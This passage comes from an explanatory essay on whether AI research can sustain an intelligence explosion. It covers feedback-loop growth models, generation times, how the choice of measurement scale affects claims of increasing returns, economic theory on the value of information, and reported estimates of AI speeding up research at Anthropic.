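| All stages of development | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, a newer estimate | 10× | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If total effort only doubled each year, the middle estimate would rise from 1.0 to 1.6. The available data therefore don't show which side of the threshold software is on.

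Even a precise estimate of λ/β would not determine how soon the singularity comes. Suppose λ/β is 1.2 and efficiency starts out tripling each year. If β = 0.8, then p is 1.16 and the singularity comes after 5.7 years, but if β = 0.2, then p is 1.04 and it takes 23 years. Steady historical growth lets us estimate only the ratio, so it cannot distinguish these two cases.

### Several loops at once

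Better software also earns money, which buys more hardware. Hoffman models an AI whose intelligence depends on the software it writes (S) and the hardware it buys (H), combined as S^u·H^v. If u + v is above 1, growth reaches a singularity, even if software or hardware alone would have diminishing returns. To grow fastest, the AI should spend a share u/(u + v) of its effort on its own software and earn money with the rest. That share stays the same if hardware gets steadily cheaper or the AI's work gets steadily more valuable.

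Hoffman's model also bears on whether one AI would leave all others behind. If the AI can buy or license most of what it needs, its progress stays tied to the wider economy. It can pull ahead on its own only if secret improvements to its software matter enough.

A 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues generalises this to any number of inputs that feed into one another. Suppose software and computing power would each have p = 0.7 alone, but each also raises the other's rate of growth, with an elasticity of 0.4. When they grow together, the combined exponent is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so growth accelerates, which neither input could sustain by itself. But the loop through hardware takes much longer, because people have to build chips and data centres.

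### Between exponential and singular growth

With a power law, growth either has a constant or falling percentage rate, or it reaches a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this is a feature of power laws and not of feedback in general. If dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time to pass every finite level is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity.

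A singularity occurs only if f stays positive and this integral is finite. For f(A) = A·log(A), it is infinite. Substituting u = ln A gives du/dt = u, so u grows exponentially and A grows as the exponential of an exponential. Starting from A = e at t = 0, A is about 15 at t = 1, about 1,600 at t = 2 and over 500 million at t = 3. The percentage growth rate rises without limit, but A is finite at every date.

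Such growth could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. But even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find, or for researchers to duplicate work, would prevent it. If improvement were continuous, this middle case would be mainly of theoretical interest.

### Generation time

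AI improves in steps, however, because a company has to design, train and test a model before the model can help build its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it matters more to a singularity than the size of each improvement.

Suppose each generation adds A² to capability A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million over five generations. If each generation takes a year, this is extremely fast growth over five years but not a singularity. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², with the same starting level, reaches infinity after one year.

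If Tₙ is the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ is the capability it adds, growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite;
- the sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The first condition is necessary because otherwise only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The second is necessary because A stays bounded if the gains add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations. Together, the conditions are sufficient because infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and raise A past every level.

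A model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) meets both conditions. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research that produces these doublings. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years. Hans Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if the speed-up is not exponential. It is finite if generation n runs n² times as fast as the first, but infinite if generation n runs only n times as fast.

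The theorem classifies what happens in the limit, which can be a poor guide to what anyone would experience. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares two extreme cases. In the first, generation n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. This growth isn't singular, but starting from 1, A passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in the fourth generation, after 2.1 units of time. In the second, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, but A has gained only 10 after 9.6 units of time and 100 after 64, and the singularity comes at about 101. A government preparing for rapid change would have far more reason to worry about the first case.

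### When generations cannot get any shorter

An AI can complete some improvement loops in seconds, for example by rewriting the software that connects it to its tools, but it would soon run out of such improvements if the model itself stayed the same. A loop that improves the initial training method takes months, and one that requires a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers it very unlikely that people or AI systems could shorten such loops indefinitely.

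If a generation in Solomonoff's model can never take less than three months, the four years no longer end in a singularity:

| Years | Speed, no minimum | Speed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2× | 2× |
| 3 | 4× | 4× |
| 3.75 | 16× | 16× |
| 4 | infinite | 32× |
| 5 | | 512× |
| 6 | | 8,192× |

The two versions are identical for 3.75 years, as growth in speed accelerates from about 1.4-fold a year. Speed then settles into exponential growth of 16-fold a year, which would later slow as the technology approached its limits. Even without lasting acceleration, research at ten times today's speed would fit a decade of progress into a year.

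These models describe gains in efficiency more easily than gains in intelligence. When A is computational efficiency, its growth provides more copies of the same researcher, or a faster one, so capability acts only as a rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that this is really a labour explosion. Such an explosion may set a lower bound on progress, because the AI researchers could also work on making better minds. But if current types of model have a ceiling on some tasks, for instance because their training provides no way to tell whether an answer is good, even unlimited efficiency might not raise it.

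### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, to estimate whether AI now contributes enough to research to keep progress accelerating with staff and computing power held fixed. Past models suggest that tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. When λ/β is 1, progress accelerates only if those 7 points more than triple research effort, so each point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

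They then estimate how much speed-up each additional point has recently brought. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold speed-up. Going from no speed-up to fourfold over 16 points is a gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold speed-up over the same 16 points.

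This conclusion depends heavily on λ/β. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the earlier table, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the 9% would exceed it. But Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold speed-up very likely an overestimate. A twofold speed-up would mean about 4% per point, below both thresholds. METR (2026) also found serious problems with an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, including its sample size, its wording and people's difficulty in judging their own speed-up.

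The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the current value may be higher. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Acceleration could also begin and then stop. If the software that runs calculations on a chip already uses half the chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts where results are easy to check, and think AI's progress on research benchmarks might accelerate without AI improving as fast at other valuable work.

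METR tested how much AI could contribute, without human help, to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, participants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and each 1% gain took very roughly 16 hours of human work. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, continued from an advanced point in the contest and made only small contributions. Starting so late made the test hard because people had already found the easier improvements.

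### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work had reached AL5.

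The share of research work that AI leads does not determine how much faster the research goes. If the 26% that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If collaboration with Claude also halves the time for another 64%, and the remaining 10% is unchanged, research would be 2.4 times as fast. The index is compatible with both speed-ups. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to rate AI's work carries its own risks.

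Other steps may also become slower as coding speeds up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and that the company called this an example of Amdahl's law.

In November, METR published a more direct estimate, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the results. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that AI's work probably caused most of the acceleration. Six weeks earlier, the report published with Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

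Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise an unchanged trend. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. Including the most recent of them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A twofold speed-up is strong evidence that the loop exists, but it doesn't establish that the loop sustains itself. If AI assistance doubled the pace of research once and then stopped improving it, capabilities would advance twice as fast from then on, with no further acceleration. To distinguish a one-time gain from a self-sustaining loop, outsiders would need to know how much of the speed-up came from additional staff and computing power, and whether each new model speeds up research by more than the last. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of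 bottlenecks from the published version. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

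## Why increasing returns are hard to formalise

Whether each new model speeds up research by more than the last can depend on the scale used to measure capability and the range considered. Economists ran into several of the same difficulties when they studied information and growth, and some of their solutions apply here too.

### Returns that depend on the scale

Suppose each hour of thinking halves a thinker's error rate, so that accuracy is 50% after one hour, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. The same record looks different on other scales:

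| Hours | Accuracy | Odds of a right answer | Questions per mistake | Times the error has halved | Chance of ten right answers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 75% | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 8 | 3 | 26% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 15 | 16 | 4 | 52% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 31 | 32 | 5 | 73% |

Whether returns to thinking time increase depends on how performance is measured. Suppose the error rate starts at 100% and halves with each hour of thinking. Accuracy rises by 25 percentage points in the second hour and 12.5 in the third, so returns diminish. The odds of a right answer rise by 2 in the second hour, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth, so returns increase. Returns are constant if performance is measured by the number of times the error rate has halved. If a client pays only for ten right answers in a row, the expected payment rises by more each hour up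 to the fourth, and by less each hour after that.

If performance q(t) always rises with time, a change of scale can turn it into any other rising curve h(t). Let q⁻¹(x) be the time at which performance reaches x. Replacing each score x with h(q⁻¹(x)) then makes performance at time t equal to h(t). A claim of increasing returns therefore has no content until someone fixes the scale.

Chess ratings raise the same problem, because Elo is a logarithm of the odds. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that papers sometimes describe the progress of chess programs as only linear. It is roughly linear in Elo points, but a program that gains the same number of points every year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, which is exponential progress.

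A dispute between Bostrom and the philosopher David Thorstad may depend partly on how intelligence is measured. Bostrom suggested that the intelligence of artificial systems had been doubling every 18 months. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad replies that better hardware has historically produced only sublinear growth in intelligence. Suppose hardware doubles every 18 months and each doubling adds 70 Elo points, the gain chess programmers often quote for a doubling of thinking time. The rating then rises linearly, by about 47 points a year, while the odds of beating a fixed opponent double about every 31 months. Both descriptions are accurate, but we can't tell from either how fast intelligence grew.

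### Which units to use

A scale is easier to defend if people care about it for its own sake. Money is the obvious candidate because it allows the gain from an hour's thought to be compared directly with its cost. But a price depends on the market as well as the thinker. In the table, the same thinking would give diminishing returns for a client who pays for each right answer, but increasing returns over the first few hours for one who needs ten right answers in a row. Counting finished tasks avoids prices but requires deciding which tasks are equal. For example, a mathematician who proves ten lemmas one week and one theorem the next is not obviously less productive in the second week.

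Another option is to measure a performance by how long a weaker thinker would need to match it. This only requires knowing when two performances are equal, so it doesn't depend on how they are scored. For the same reason, the exchange rates between training and thinking time stay the same under any change in the scale of performance. In the first rate model, a thinker with a = 2 always achieves in one hour what a thinker with a = 1 achieves in two.

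In the ceiling model, a stronger thinker's time cannot always be measured in a weaker thinker's hours. If the stronger thinker has c = 0.6 and the weaker one c = 0.3, one hour of the stronger thinker's time is equivalent to 2.3 of the weaker one's, two hours to 6.2, and two and a half to 10.6. After 2.8 hours the stronger thinker reaches a score of 30%, which the weaker one never does, so the equivalent time becomes infinite. Both thinkers have diminishing returns in problems solved, but the stronger one's returns increase when measured in the weaker one's hours.

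### What survives a change of scale

Some conclusions hold on every scale, such as whether another hour helps at all and which of two answers is better. Ord calls two measures of capability similar if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. He adds that if one measure becomes infinite at a finite date, any similar measure does so on the same date. For example, a capability A and its logarithm B = ln A are similar. If dA/dt = A², then dB/dt = e^B, and both become infinite at the same time. Whether growth is exponential, however, depends on the scale, because exponential growth in A is linear growth in B.

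A measure with an upper limit can reach that limit at the same moment that a related measure without one becomes infinite. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures. If an AI system's reliability reaches 100% on some date, its time between failures becomes infinite on that date, even if nothing else remarkable happens. Ord compares this to the singularity at the event horizon in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which physicists took decades to establish came only from the choice of coordinates.

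METR's time horizon could behave similarly. An AI system with an infinite horizon would perform the kinds of task in the benchmark perfectly, at any length. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and other systems might solve harder problems with much less computation. Ord adds that a horizon measures duration, not speed, so a rise towards infinity wouldn't by itself shorten the time between one AI generation and the next.

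### Why a local measurement cannot settle it

Singular growth requires the integral of 1/f(A) to be finite over all levels of capability from today's upwards. Even if everyone agrees on a scale, researchers can measure only part of that range. Within that part, they can estimate a local elasticity, the percentage rise in the rate of progress from 1% more capability.

Suppose, as a made-up case, that A starts at 1 and dA/dt = A^1.5 until A reaches 1,000, then 1,000·A^0.5 after that. The measured elasticity would be 1.5 during the first thousandfold improvement, but A would never become infinite in finite time. If the exponents were swapped, so that dA/dt = A^0.5 up to 1,000 and A^1.5/1,000 beyond it, the elasticity would be 0.5 for the first 61 units of time, but A would become infinite after about 124 units.

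Rising growth rates are just as ambiguous. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would be about 1,300 times its starting level after one year and 3 trillion times after two, but it would never become infinite at any finite time.

The choice of scale matters here too. If dA/dt = A^1.5, the elasticity is 1.5 at every level. On the scale B = ln A, the same process is dB/dt = e^(0.5B), and the elasticity is B/2, which stays below 1 until A passes 7.4. A researcher using the second scale before that point would have reported diminishing returns, even though A becomes infinite in finite time.

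Ord still treats a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He suggests also looking at how the elasticity has been changing and how far the generation time could fall, and thinks it may be worth requiring AI companies to report their generation times. He expects prediction to be extremely hard near the borderline because measurements of intelligence are so noisy.

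### When a little information is worth nothing

Increasing returns can also come from the structure of a decision. Radner and Stiglitz's *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984) showed that under certain conditions a very small amount of information has zero marginal value. Free information never hurts someone who can ignore it, so if information has any value, its marginal value must rise above zero somewhere, and returns increase over that range.

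Consider a company deciding whether to launch a product with a 60% chance of success. Success earns 100, failure loses 100, and doing nothing earns 0. Without more information, the company launches and expects a profit of 20. It can first pay for a study that gives a yes or no and is right with probability r. If r is 55%, a "no" lowers the chance of success only to 55%, and the company launches anyway. A study cannot change the decision until r passes 60%, so a less accurate one is worth nothing. Above 60%, each percentage point of accuracy adds 1 to the expected profit, so a study that is always right adds 40.

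Choices that vary smoothly can give a similar result. Suppose someone states a probability for an event that is 50% likely, and receives a penalty equal to the square of the gap between that probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A hint that is right with probability 0.5 + θ reduces the average penalty from 0.25 to 0.25 − θ². The first percentage point of accuracy lowers the penalty by 0.0001 and the last lowers it by 0.0099, which is 99 times as much. A weak hint moves the best answer only slightly, and a slight move near the best answer hardly changes the average penalty.

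Thinking that accumulates evidence can yield little at first for the same reason. If the company analyses the product itself, and its analysis follows the drift-diffusion model with v = σ = 1, the first hundredth of a unit of time adds 0.08 to the expected profit, the second adds 0.39 and the third 0.53. The gain per hundredth peaks at about 0.57 and then declines.

### Where the theorem fails

*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) extended the theorem beyond the original case of finitely many signals and states of the world. Roughly, the theorem requires that the best decision changes gradually as information improves from nothing, and that the information doesn't improve too suddenly.

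The first condition fails if the decision maker starts out indifferent. If the product's chance of success were exactly 50%, any hint would be enough to decide the company's choice, and the first percentage point of accuracy would be worth 1. The second condition fails if a small amount of information sometimes settles the question completely. Suppose a test does this with probability θ and otherwise gives no result. In the 60% case the test is worth 40θ, so returns are constant from the start.

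Much also depends on how the amount of information, θ, enters the model. Let s be the unknown quantity and ε random noise with a standard normal distribution. The theorem can apply when someone observes s·θ + ε, but it can fail when they observe s·√θ + ε, because √θ rises so steeply from zero. Chade and Schlee say that economists know very little about how to choose between such forms. The drift-diffusion model has the second form, with time as θ. The company's analysis still started slowly, because the company had only two options and already preferred one.

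Even when the first bit of information has value, returns need not diminish. Chade and Schlee construct a case with the second kind of observation, and payoffs with no upper limit, in which every further observation is worth more than the one before. They cite a result by Moscarini and Smith that with finitely many actions and states, the marginal value of further observations eventually falls. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition on the information alone that makes the first bit worthless whatever the decision maker's preferences.

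Chade and Schlee argue that changing the units of information cannot remove this problem once the cost of information is included. If the company pays 0.5 per percentage point of accuracy, its net gain falls to −5 at r = 60% and then rises to 15 at r = 100%. Renumbering the studies can make this dip wider or narrower, but the net gain still falls before it rises.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gets the opposite result by measuring information by how much it changes beliefs on average, for example how much it reduces uncertainty. If the decision maker can choose the most useful information of each amount, returns never increase and the first bit always has value. The proof relies on mixing, since with half the budget the company could take a 50% chance of getting the full study, which is worth half as much as getting it for certain. If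 an adversary instead picked the least useful information of each amount, the first bit would be worthless for nearly all starting beliefs.

A thinker cannot always mix in this way. If a proof takes ten uninterrupted hours, spending one hour on it does not give a 10% chance of finishing it. Someone with ten such proofs to write can get the same average return, but only by spending all the available time on one of them.

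### All or nothing

Suppose a problem yields h² after h hours of work, and someone has ten hours to divide between two such problems. An even split yields 50, and putting all the time into one problem yields 100. The textbook rule of equalising marginal returns gives the even split, which is the worst way to divide the ten hours. If each problem yielded √h instead, the even split would be best, yielding about 4.5 compared with 3.2 from working on only one problem.

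The company's demand for research is also all or nothing. At a fixed price per percentage point, it buys a perfect study if the price is below 0.8 and no study if it is above. According to Chade and Schlee, Radner and Stiglitz concluded from this pattern that nobody buys small amounts of information, that demand jumps when the price changes slightly, and that people tend to specialise in producing information.

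Such a market may have no equilibrium price. Suppose the only supplier can provide 20 percentage points of accuracy. The company wants 50 points if the price is below 0.8 and none if it is above. At exactly 0.8, the company is indifferent between buying 50 points and buying none, but it would lose money by buying 20.

All-or-nothing choices also make increasing returns hard to observe. People facing such a choice either skip the problem or work on it until returns diminish, so records of how long people choose to work contain few cases where someone stopped while returns were still rising.

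Economists who study growth ran into the same problem on a larger scale, because an idea costs the same to produce however many people use it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a $1 million innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1%, which is a terrible investment for a $10 million company but a great one for a $1 billion company.

Increasing returns are hard to fit into a theory of competition. If output is Y = A·L, where A is the stock of ideas and L is the number of workers, then doubling the workers doubles output, and doubling both workers and ideas quadruples it. Under perfect competition, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is A. Total wages are then A·L, which is all of output, so nothing is left to pay for ideas.

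Romer (1989) recalls in *Increasing Returns and New Developments in the Theory of Growth* that relying on perfect competition at first forced growth theory to narrow its scope. New tools later let economists ask broader questions, such as why growth rates have tended to rise over time. One of Romer's solutions was to let knowledge spill over between firms. Suppose a firm's output is k^0.5·K^0.7, where k is its own knowledge and K is the average firm's. A firm that doubles only its own knowledge raises its output by 41%, so it faces diminishing returns and a competitive equilibrium can exist. If every firm doubles its knowledge, output rises by a factor of 2.3. Firms invest too little in this equilibrium because they ignore the benefit to others. Romer also assumed diminishing returns in the production of new knowledge, so that the growth rate wouldn't rise without limit.

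Another solution was to drop perfect competition. If an inventor can charge more for a product than it costs to make, for instance because of a patent, the profit pays for the research.

In the spillover model, every firm has diminishing returns, but the economy as a whole has increasing returns. An AI company that sees diminishing returns to its own research therefore can't conclude that returns are diminishing across the whole field.

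### Gains that may happen only once

A smooth curve also implies that a gain can be repeated. Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not, which seems to show large returns to a better brain, but Yudkowsky examines an argument that most of this difference came from one-time gains.

There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans communicate much better. The more of the difference in achievement we attribute to population size and communication, the less we can attribute to brains. One reply is that communication and intelligence work together, since chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. But speech and writing also let thinking accumulate across populations and centuries. If gaining that ability was a threshold, humans have already crossed it, and bigger brains will not bring the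 same gain again.

Humans may be only 1% of the way over the threshold for sharing their thinking, whereas AI systems might copy complete skills to one another. But the first 1% may have been worth more than the other 99%. In a simple model, N people who share a fraction c of their thinking achieve N·c, with a minimum of 1, which is what one person achieves alone. A thousand people who share 1% achieve 10, while 100 million who share nothing achieve 1. But a thousand who share everything achieve only 1,000, while 100 million who share 1% achieve 1 million.

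Yudkowsky notes that noise or inefficiency would blur such a sharp result. He also asks why, if accumulating knowledge was a single threshold, the printing press seems to have brought much larger returns than writing or speech did.

The other proposed threshold is generality. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable, so Egan's future contains no superintelligences. Yudkowsky finds this argument much weaker, because it conflicts with his example of people who can never learn linear algebra. A mind that could rewrite itself to represent any new problem would also clearly be more general than a human mind. The best support for the argument is that people seem able to grasp every future technology they have imagined, but he doesn't consider this strong evidence that greater powers of abstraction would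 be useless.

He replies more broadly that every gain happens only once, as the invention of the steam engine did, and that this is no reason to expect gains to stop now. He accepts that human ancestors crossed important thresholds, but is extremely sceptical that all the big ones are in the past. People still cannot expand onto new hardware, for example, or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. He concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about thresholds. This weakens both sides' arguments, because nobody can tell from a curve fitted to three past jumps whether there will be a fourth.

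### Predictable and chaotic fields

A single curve for the returns to thinking also averages over fields that may behave very differently. If the error in predicting a planet's position grows in proportion to time, ten times the precision makes the useful forecast ten times as long. In the earlier weather example, where errors double every two days, the same improvement adds less than a week to the forecast.

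Ord points out that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose an unbalanced game, and might find it intractable to predict chaotic systems or other agents. Some tasks also have a best possible result that people already reach. For example, two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, however long they think.

A single measure of returns across fields also depends on how the fields are combined. Suppose output equals the input x in one field and 1 + log₂ x in another. At x = 1,024, the outputs are 1,024 and 11. Their average is about 518 and rises almost linearly with x, but a project that needs equal amounts of both can produce only 11. Whether AI research has increasing returns could therefore depend on whether it can avoid its slow parts, such as judging work that can't be checked automatically.

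### Attempts at a general theory

Yudkowsky proposed handling this uncertainty with a large set of possible curves instead of a single best fit. The first step in "Three Steps Toward Formality" is to write each existing position on the intelligence explosion as explicit curves relating investment to output, and to state which historical facts are supposed to rule out which curves. The second is to put these positions into a common model so that people can compare their assumptions. The third, which is much harder, is to cover a range of curves wide enough to include something like the truth, give more weight to simpler curves, update those weights on the historical evidence, and test how much the answers change when the model does.

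Yudkowsky uses human evolution as evidence about the returns to thinking. If extra thinking had brought our ancestors little benefit, better brain "algorithms" should have led to smaller brains, because a more efficient brain can do the same work with less tissue. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He infers that better algorithms raised the return to brain size, but says we can learn very little from this about how large the return was. In a formal model, this growth would rule out sharply diminishing returns over that range of brain sizes, but it would fit many other curves.

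He expected even a successful model to give only crude answers to a few questions. He thinks history rules out most regular curves that would not lead to an explosion. The 2013 paper argues for this informally and leaves the formal model as an open problem. It also warns against considering a set of curves too narrow to include the true one. For example, a set limited to power laws would leave out growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity, which Ord considers the default when AI improves in discrete generations.

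Some returns may be impossible to formalise. A thinker much smarter than people might find options that nobody has imagined, and because it would pick the good ones, these unknown options raise its expected returns. Yudkowsky recognises that this argument is insensitive to the facts because nobody could refute it. He knows of no good procedure for deciding how much weight to give it.

An unfinished series of forum posts was meant to build a theory of reinvestment from definitions. An agent's "successor" is the most capable agent it can create in a fixed time τ using all its resources. An agent can be its own successor, so capability never falls from one generation to the next. The author planned to start with the least capable agent that could build a better one and study how capability grew from each successor to the next. The author hoped to find an upper limit on this growth that could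 serve as a safety guarantee.

The posts assign each agent a number for its capability without defining the scale, so a phrase such as "faster than linear" has no fixed meaning. The framework also gives every generation the same length, which rules out singular growth. If the real cycle gets shorter, the framework must represent this as a larger jump in capability within one generation.

Readers objected that the posts contained only definitions, and that fitting functions to data rarely helps predict new situations. The author later rejected the approach as prematurely rigorous and decided that lines of descent were the wrong framework, but still considered the subject important.

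Formalising can still be useful because it makes people write down what they had only assumed. Anyone might guess that shorter generations speed up growth, but it took a formal model to show how much singular growth depends on them. Theory can also suggest experiments. The forum author proposed giving weak AI agents a description of their own design and letting them suggest changes. The best candidates would then be trained to a similar extent, and the process would repeat over many generations. The experiment would stop before the agents became dangerous, so the resulting curve would cover only weak agents, and its shape would still depend on how the experimenters measured capability.
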